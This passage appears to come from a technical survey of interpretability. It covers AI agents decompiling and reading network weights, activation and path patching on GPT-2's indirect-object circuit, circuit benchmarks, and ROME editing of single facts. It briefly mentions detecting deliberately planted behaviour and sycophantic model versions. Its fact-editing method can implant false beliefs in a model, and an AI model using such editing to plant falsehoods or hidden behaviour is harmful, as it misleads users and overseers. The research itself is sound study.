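Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states in the test. They also described the same mechanism. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network depends on the bricks. Opus 5.5 needed about six minutes and Astra about four. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that can't write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled this network without error.

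This is possible because the network's weights are unusual. Only about 4% of them are nonzero, and the largest is 1,000. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a unit computes $500(c - p)$, where $c$ is the column where the ball will land and $p$ is the paddle's column, and then applies a function that levels off at both ends. Both columns are whole numbers, so $500(c - p)$ is either zero or at least 500 away from zero. The unit is therefore fully on or fully off whenever the columns differ, and a line of code such as "if the ball will land to the right, move right" can replace it exactly. The units in Opus 5.5's own Breakout network switch more gradually, with weights of ±3, and that network translates exactly into rules only for boards that can occur in real games.

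A Breakout network trained in the usual way has almost no zero weights, and the median size of its weights is 0.08. Its units can take many values between on and off, and the next layer combines all of them. A program could repeat this arithmetic, but it would be the same network in another notation. Shorter rules would have to drop many small contributions, which would change the chosen move whenever two moves had nearly equal scores. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to decompile a trained network, so nobody has measured how closely such rules could match it.

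Trained networks may still be easier to describe than this suggests. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses preliminary audits in which Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole appears to mean the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) Knowing each neuron's main job would help a great deal, but it would describe the network much less exactly than a program that matches every output.

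### Models trained to read weights

Astra and Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models. Kabra and colleagues instead trained a language model with 3 billion weights specifically to read other networks. The networks it read were tiny transformers with one block and about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. The language model received each row of a weight matrix as a single token, with a tag for the matrix it came from.

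The first goal was to predict a target's output from its weights. The reader first had to learn to multiply a matrix by a vector. Its accuracy stayed at chance, around 10%, for about 2,000 training steps and then suddenly rose to 92%. It could not learn to predict the output of a whole MLP layer in one step, and its accuracy stalled at 45%. The MLP only adds a correction to its starting vector, and a classifier that used that vector alone scored 45.1%. The reader was relying on the same vector and not using the MLP's weights.

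Kabra and colleagues then split the work between the reader and ordinary code. The reader did five separate multiplications for each run of the target, and the code handled the steps between them. This combination reached 99.0% accuracy on new networks. It shows that a language model can learn to use weights as data, but the model needed the code to combine its results.

In a second stage, they trained the model to answer questions about a network's condition, such as whether it had dead neurons. They found that this also helped expose deliberately planted behaviour, which a later section covers. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the overall detection score from 0.81 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This suggests that multiplying matrices and spotting unusual ones are largely different skills.

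Scaling this up is hard because a large model's weights don't fit into the input of the model reading them. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* uses the example of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights and accepts 131,072 tokens. At one weight per token, it could take in 0.0016% of a model its own size. Packing 4,096 weights into each token would raise that to 6.7%. The reading model would also have to learn to ignore the order of the attention heads.

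### Reading with tools

An agent can use code to analyse matrices that it could never read as text. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests this on ten reading tasks. In one kind of task, the agent identifies what a small network was trained to do. In another, it finds induction heads in transformers without their embeddings. These heads continue a repeated passage by copying what followed last time. In others, the agent uses the difference between two checkpoints to identify the concept that a round of fine-tuning taught.

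Agents can use NumPy, a numerical library for Python, to compute quantities such as singular values, but they aren't allowed to run the network. The software tracks each calculation and flags any sequence that looks like a forward pass. Marasini and colleagues also reorder or rotate the internal parts of the networks, so an agent can't rely on remembered positions.

GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The smaller Claude models Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 got 0.671 and 0.656, and DeepSeek v4-flash got 0.470. Runs that the software flagged counted as zero, and nobody had reviewed them yet, so the true scores may be higher. Each model ran each task only once or twice, and the narrow gap between Haiku and Sonnet is probably noise.

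Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, thinks there is little mystery in such results. In a post that Goworek and colleagues quote, Nanda describes Astra as "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research". (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network through the workings of its parts.) Takehi and colleagues' experiment on small transformers with 7.2 million weights supports this view. Astra used Python to find the attention heads that copy earlier text by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published and the prompt never mentioned. In its basic form, the method computes

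$$C = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ produces the logits. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ estimates how much attending to token $b$ raises the score of token $a$. Large numbers on the diagonal mean that the head makes the tokens it attends to more likely to appear again. The formula needs no prompts, but it leaves out normalisation and everything that other parts of the model do to the signal.

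Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues also suspect that the skills came from later training. Astra and two earlier OpenAI models split twelve test texts into the same numbers of tokens. This would be consistent with all three being trained further from one base model, but a lab can also reuse its vocabulary in a new base model.

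Nanda's description fits the experiments with tools well. It fits those without tools less well, since people don't normally read 17,253 numbers unaided, but even there Astra mostly recovered what a heatmap shows. An agent that applies familiar methods quickly could still be very useful. Goworek and colleagues point out that interpretability research now produces millions of features, far more than people can inspect.

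Some behaviours seem hard to find without running the model. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million weights, was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Astra failed when it had only Python and the weights. It was right all three times when it could also run the model on up to 16 texts and see the attention patterns, but not the text the model generated.

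## How does activation patching find the parts that cause a behaviour?

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. This can show whether the part that produced the activation matters for a particular behaviour, which is hard to tell from the weights alone.

Suppose someone wants to know how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experiment has four steps:

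1. Run the model on this clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of an MLP layer, with its stored value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".

The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other part of interest.

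Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the parts that handle the language or the type of question should have similar activations in both runs, and patching them changes little. The experiment therefore finds only parts that respond to the difference between the prompts. Pairing the clean prompt with its Italian translation would instead find parts that represent the language.

A common way to measure the output is the logit difference $d$, which here is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the result so that 0 means no improvement on the corrupted run and 1 means a full return to the clean one:

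$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch, the recovery is 3.5 / 5.0, or 0.70. Recovery is below 0 if the patch lowers the logit difference below −2.0, and above 1 if the patch raises it above 3.0.

A late part can have a high recovery just by passing on what earlier parts computed, so a high recovery doesn't prove that the part computed the answer. For example, replacing the final token's whole residual stream after the last block always gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

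### Restoring and breaking a behaviour

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, restores a behaviour in the corrupted run. The reverse, noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. The two directions can give different answers. Suppose parts A and B both feed part C, which produces the output.

| Arrangement | Restore A in the corrupted run | Break A in the clean run |
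|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour fails |
| C needs A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

Suppose parts A and B both feed into C, and the behaviour depends on C. Restoring A's clean activation while B stays corrupted tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting A while B stays intact tests whether it is necessary. If C needs both inputs, restoring only one of them doesn't bring the behaviour back, so A and B can be identified only by corrupting them one at a time. If either input is enough, the behaviour survives corrupting one of them, so they have to be identified by restoring them one at a time.

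Transformers contain both arrangements. A head that relies on an earlier head is an "and", and spare heads that can do the same job are an "or". The difference matters for editing because disabling only one of two interchangeable parts has no visible effect.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of patching is a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model finishes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

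The goal was to find a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that together produce the behaviour. Ordinary patching isn't precise enough, because changing one head affects everything after it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only where that output reaches a chosen receiver directly, through the residual stream and the MLP layers but not through other heads. The receiver can be the final logits or the queries of a later head. Everything after the receiver runs as normal. For the corrupted prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice.

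They worked backwards from the output. Patching the direct paths to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the score of the right name (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0). These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To find what directs these heads' attention, they patched the paths into the heads' queries, which led to four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching the paths into those four heads' values led to earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

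| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Use that information to detect the repeat in another way |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
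| Negative name mover (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (eight heads) | Copy names if the name movers stop working |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three random names. With only the circuit's 26 heads intact, the model kept 87% of the logit difference. The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, whereas adding a sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

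They also looked for parts missing from the circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two behaved alike for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original 3.56. The full model evidently had other ways to do the task.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits give the same answer as the model on each prompt, including prompts the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automated methods matched GPT-2 small's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that is often right when the model is wrong is a poor guide to fixing the model's mistakes.

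Other heads accounted for many of the errors that the hand-built circuit had failed to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues added 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the added heads changed which positions the name movers attended to, and the circuit gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".

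### Choosing the corruption and the measure

The choice of corrupted prompt can change which parts seem important. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones. They tested both on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the measured effect around layer 16, two to five times higher than with swapped words, which produced no clear peak. Researchers have used the noise method, often called causal tracing, to decide where to edit facts (see the next section).

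Noise may exaggerate some effects because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. The indirect-object circuit provides some evidence for this. Normally the name movers give the indirect object an average of 0.58 of their attention. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", they still work normally but pick out the other name. Adding noise to that word instead split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery of 1.04 with swapped words but only 0.49 with noise, presumably because the noise had also disturbed other inputs to the name movers. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, but they don't claim that results from noise are false.

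The results also depend on which words change. Patching individual heads found only one of the three name movers when the corruption changed the second "John", but almost every variant of the experiment found all three when it changed the first "John" and "Mary".

The results also depend on how the output is measured. Head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, pushes the model towards the wrong name. This effect showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability of the right name, which was already down to 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

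Both papers favour the logit difference, but it can mislead too. In the corrupted run, the model gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. A patch that simply damages the model will probably lower the wrong answer's logit, which makes the logit difference look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps catch this.

### Estimating effects with gradients

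Exact patching is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but slow for a larger model, or for the many connections between parts. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a single backward pass, as described in the first section:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $M$ is the output measure, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run.

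The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose $M = a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true change in $M$ is 8. The gradient at $a = 1$ is 2 and $a$ changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang measured such errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, and was generally largest for factual recall. On the indirect-object task, the gradient estimate understated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4. The head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the estimate, so anyone who checked only the top 20 would have missed it.

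Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. They add a correction for this curvature:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. For $M = a^2$, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the first-order estimate gives the true change of 8. For a real model, one more backward pass gives the correction without computing all of $H$.

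On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the correction reduced the average error from 18% to 12%, and dividing the patch into five small steps reduced it to 3%. But in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for the approximation, while five steps reduced the error to 18%. Five steps helped little on factual recall, reducing the error in Llama-3.1-8B only from 53% to 49%.

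If the correction is large compared with the original estimate, that estimate is unreliable. In GPT-2 small, correcting only the estimates flagged by this check gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The check also flagged head 4.11. A sensible procedure is to screen every part with gradients, correct the doubtful estimates and then patch the leading candidates exactly.

### When other parts compensate

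Even an exact patch can understate a part's importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup name movers, heads that normally contribute little, had begun to copy the name instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 developed these heads because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but they didn't test this.

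Researchers call this compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. It is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which it made up for about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% is often enough to detect the original part, but a ranking of parts by their remaining effect can still be badly wrong.

Self-repair is one case of a broader problem. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the effect of patching one part also includes its interactions with other parts, because the result depends on their states. The score can therefore miss some parts and overstate the effects of others.

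One remedy is to stop the later parts from reacting. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) corrupt the part under test while holding selected later parts at their clean values, and average the results over many selections. Without this step, the effect on the logit difference was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which made the backups look more important. With it, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

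Holding later parts fixed doesn't always help. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of important heads instead of scoring heads one by one. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed during this search made its results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the chosen heads more specific to the task, but removing them had less effect on the task.

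Compensation also makes the effects of permanent edits harder to predict. The experiment with fixed parts measures what a head contributes while the rest of the model stays the same. After someone deletes the head from the weight file, the outputs of later layers can change in response. The actual effect may therefore be much smaller than the experiment suggests, so the edited model needs to be tested separately.

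### Patching one direction

A single activation vector usually carries several kinds of information. Researchers therefore sometimes patch only one direction within it and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed for a misleading reason. A network with three neurons is enough to show how:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

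The first neuron contains the input $x$ but has no effect on the output $y$. The second could affect $y$ but is always zero. The third alone determines $y$.

With $x = 1$, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With $x = 3$, they are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. We then patch the first run with the second, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The difference between the runs is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched activations are therefore (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

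The patch has a perfect recovery of 1, although it does not change the third neuron, which normally carries the information. Instead, it activates a dormant neuron based on a difference in a neuron that has no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion, and found examples in GPT-2 models on the indirect-object task and factual recall.

This could happen in real MLP layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small mathematics model from earlier sections, each MLP layer turns 8,960 neuron activations into 1,536 output numbers, so at least 7,424 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. A researcher can calculate these directions from the output matrix, remove them from the patched direction and repeat the experiment. If the recovery then falls sharply, the original patch probably depended on differences that normally have no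 effect on the layer's output.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as an explanation. The three-neuron example still shows that a successful patch doesn't establish which route the model normally uses. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output, as long as the change also works on other prompts.

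### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have proposed many automatic ways to find circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare them. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

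Each method ranks the parts of a model or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top fraction $k$, patches everything else with activations from a corrupted prompt and calculates how much of the original logit difference remains. This quantity, the faithfulness $f(k)$, is 0 when nothing remains and 1 when the circuit matches the full model. Two scores combine the results for circuits of different sizes:

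$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, as is a lower CMD. If a circuit overshoots by favouring the right answer twice as strongly as the full model, $f$ is 2, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was the best of the original methods on average. It scores connections using gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Its CMD was 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking, and 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

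Exact patching of each connection didn't always give the best results. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. Mueller and colleagues suggest this was partly because the method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, and those results may not predict what happens when many change together.

A public competition later that year brought modest improvements. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report that averaging several methods gave some of the best CPR scores. Another team got strong CMD scores partly by discarding connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others.

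*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking instead of calculating it from separate effects. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size, partly patches everything outside the current circuit and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. It came first on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

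An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full models do. They may leave out parts that normally suppress the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner's circuits with the Matryoshka attribution circuits that Arora and colleagues had released, using $1 - \mathrm{CMD}$ summed over 12 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner's circuits scored 9.1 out of a possible 12, and Matryoshka attribution's scored 1.0. Matryoshka attribution, the leaderboard's winner, is therefore good at finding parts that support an answer, but its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

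For editing, a more useful test is to disable the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score this by measuring how much performance the model loses on the task, then subtracting its average loss on other tasks. Over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 with one setting per model, and Matryoshka attribution averaged 0.36. Exact patching of single heads, ranked by whether they help or hurt, scored 0.47. JuntaLearner's advantage over exact patching was mostly speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 14 to 16 minutes and exact patching took 97.

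Some methods find parts that many tasks depend on. For four of five tasks on Qwen3-1.7B, disabling the heads chosen by one version of the integrated-gradients method damaged the target task about as much as disabling those chosen by the best methods. For three of the five, however, it damaged other tasks even more on average. Editing those heads to remove one ability would probably damage several others.

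### What a researcher needs to know about the model

Patching requires a working copy of the model and hook points, which are places in its code where the researcher can read and overwrite activations. The researcher must know the architecture to find them. For example, to patch one attention head, the researcher must separate its output before the model adds it to the other heads' outputs.

They also need the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and its usual prompt format. Clean and corrupted prompts should have matching tokens in matching positions, or the patch may put information about one word in the position of another. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of their arithmetic tests because both models split numbers into separate digits. Prompts for an assistant model should use the conversation format from its training, since the model may behave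 differently without it.

The behaviour must be measurable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, explains that the researcher has to express the behaviour as a pair of clean and corrupted prompts. This is easy for a choice between two names but much harder for a tendency such as flattery, which can take many forms and may develop over a whole paragraph. The model must also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answers only 3% of the school science questions correctly, so patching it on those questions would reveal little.

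None of these steps requires the training data. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and used similar sentences to calculate the average activations. But without the data, a researcher has less idea which prompts the model will handle differently. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts in the experiment. The indirect-object circuit describes how GPT-2 small completes sentences from the 15 templates, and the model may use other heads to make the same choice between names in a news article or a long story.

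## How is a single fact changed by editing a weight matrix?

Researchers can replace a fact in a language model by changing one matrix in one MLP layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, correctly completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". An edit could change that answer to "Paris". A good edit also works when someone words the prompt differently, and it doesn't change the model's answers about where Seattle's other landmarks are.

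### An MLP matrix as a store of facts

The last step of an MLP layer multiplies the neurons' activations by a matrix $W$, called the down matrix in earlier sections. If $k$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, then

$$v = Wk$$

Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a store that returns the value $v$ when given the key $k$. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small mathematics model from earlier sections, a key has 8,960 numbers and a value has 1,536.

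The hypothesis is that the key identifies a subject and the value encodes what the model recalls about it. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the activations in a middle layer form a key specific to that tower. The matrix turns this key into a value, a vector that encodes properties such as the tower's location. Attention heads in later layers then copy the relevant property to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

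One matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, it could return every value exactly. Real keys overlap, so the returned values are approximate, and the natural choice is the matrix with the smallest total squared error. Anderson and Kohonen each described such a memory in 1972, long before transformers.

### Deriving the rank-one edit

Suppose we want a new matrix $W'$ that returns the value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old pairs. With the old keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the problem is

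$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

If the original $W$ minimises the error on the old pairs, it satisfies $WC = VK^\top$, where $C = KK^\top$. The constraint adds a vector of unknowns $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), and the condition becomes

$$W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first condition from the second gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. The constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$, and the result is

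$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The change is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, which makes it a rank-one edit.

Training a language model doesn't solve this least-squares problem, so the assumption about $W$ is doubtful. But the formula can be justified without that assumption, because among all edits that store the new pair, the one it gives makes the smallest average squared change to the layer's output over the old keys.

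The effect on any other key $k$ is easier to see in this form:

$$W'k = Wk + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit always adds the same vector, scaled by the fraction, which is 1 for $k_*$ itself and should be near 0 for an unrelated subject. A ROME edit therefore acts as a conditional steering vector, like the neuron edits that Koltcov and colleagues describe, but it responds to a pattern across all the neurons in the layer.

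A rank-one edit therefore takes few numbers to describe, but it is not sparse. In the small Qwen model, 10,496 numbers would be enough to describe an edit that could change all 13.8 million weights in the matrix, or about 0.9% of the model's weights.

### A worked example

Take a store with keys and values of only two numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

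Before the edit, $W$ returns every key unchanged, so the output for (1, 0) is (1, 0). We want it to be (0, 1), so the edit must add (−1, 1) to that output.

The inverse of $C$ is

$$C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so $C^{-1}k_*$ is (2/3, −1/3) and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the row vector (1, −0.5). The new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

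The edited matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as intended. The key (1, 2) still returns (1, 2), because 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. But the key (0, 1), which used to return itself, now returns (0.5, 0.5).

The edit protects (1, 2) but changes (0, 1) because of $C$. The off-diagonal entries of $C$ are positive, so the two numbers in a typical stored key tend to have the same sign, as they do in (1, 2). If we replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, the edit would leave (0, 1) unchanged but move (1, 2) to (0, 3), and the average squared change over the stored keys would be a third larger.

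### Obtaining the key, the value and C

To find $k_*$, Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, record the activations at the name's last token and average them. The random texts, which the model generates itself, make the key less dependent on what comes before the name. Without them, the overall score in the tests described below fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

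The software finds $v_*$ with a small optimisation. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the same token with a trial vector and measures the probability of the new answer, "Paris". It then uses gradients to adjust the vector to raise this probability, and repeats the process up to 20 times without changing any weights. A second term penalises changes to the way the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The software then uses the formula to write the vector into the matrix. The edit takes about two seconds on a professional graphics card.

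The last quantity the formula needs is $C$, which describes the typical spread of the stored keys. Nobody outside the developer can collect those keys from the original training data, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ by running Wikipedia articles through the model, recording 100,000 keys and averaging $kk^\top$ over them. The scale of $C$ cancels out of ROME's formula, so an average works as well as a sum. If people use the model for something unlike Wikipedia, such as programming, an edit based on this estimate may protect the wrong keys.

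*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) disputes whether $C$ helps at all. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keys for different subjects were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04. An edit with the identity matrix in place of $C$ would therefore hardly affect other subjects, just as it left (0, 1) alone in the example. Keys for the same subject had similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 across statements, questions and instructions, but $C^{-1}$ magnifies the small differences between them, so an edit can work for a statement and fail for a question. Replacing $C$ with the identity reduced the resulting shift in the layer's output from 26.1 to 17.4. This experiment changed several facts about one subject at once, which is harder than ROME's usual task. The angles were measured between subjects, whereas Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from every token in ordinary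 text.

### Choosing a layer with causal tracing

ROME edits one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing, the version of activation patching that corrupts a prompt with random noise. For 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

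Restoring the clean residual stream near the end of the prompt had a large effect, as expected. Surprisingly, activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also mattered. Restoring the stream there after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about the subject, and they placed the edit in layer 18.

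To test the edits, they built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit counts as successful if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer should still have the higher probability. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements:

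| Method | False answer preferred | Same, with reworded prompts | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either changed facts about other subjects or failed on reworded prompts, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. The text that the edited models wrote was more uneven. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which combined the new location with other things the model had learned. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with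 the new fact than texts from the limited form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME's edits interfere with each other as they accumulate. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME worked well for ten facts but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a method for writing thousands of facts at once.

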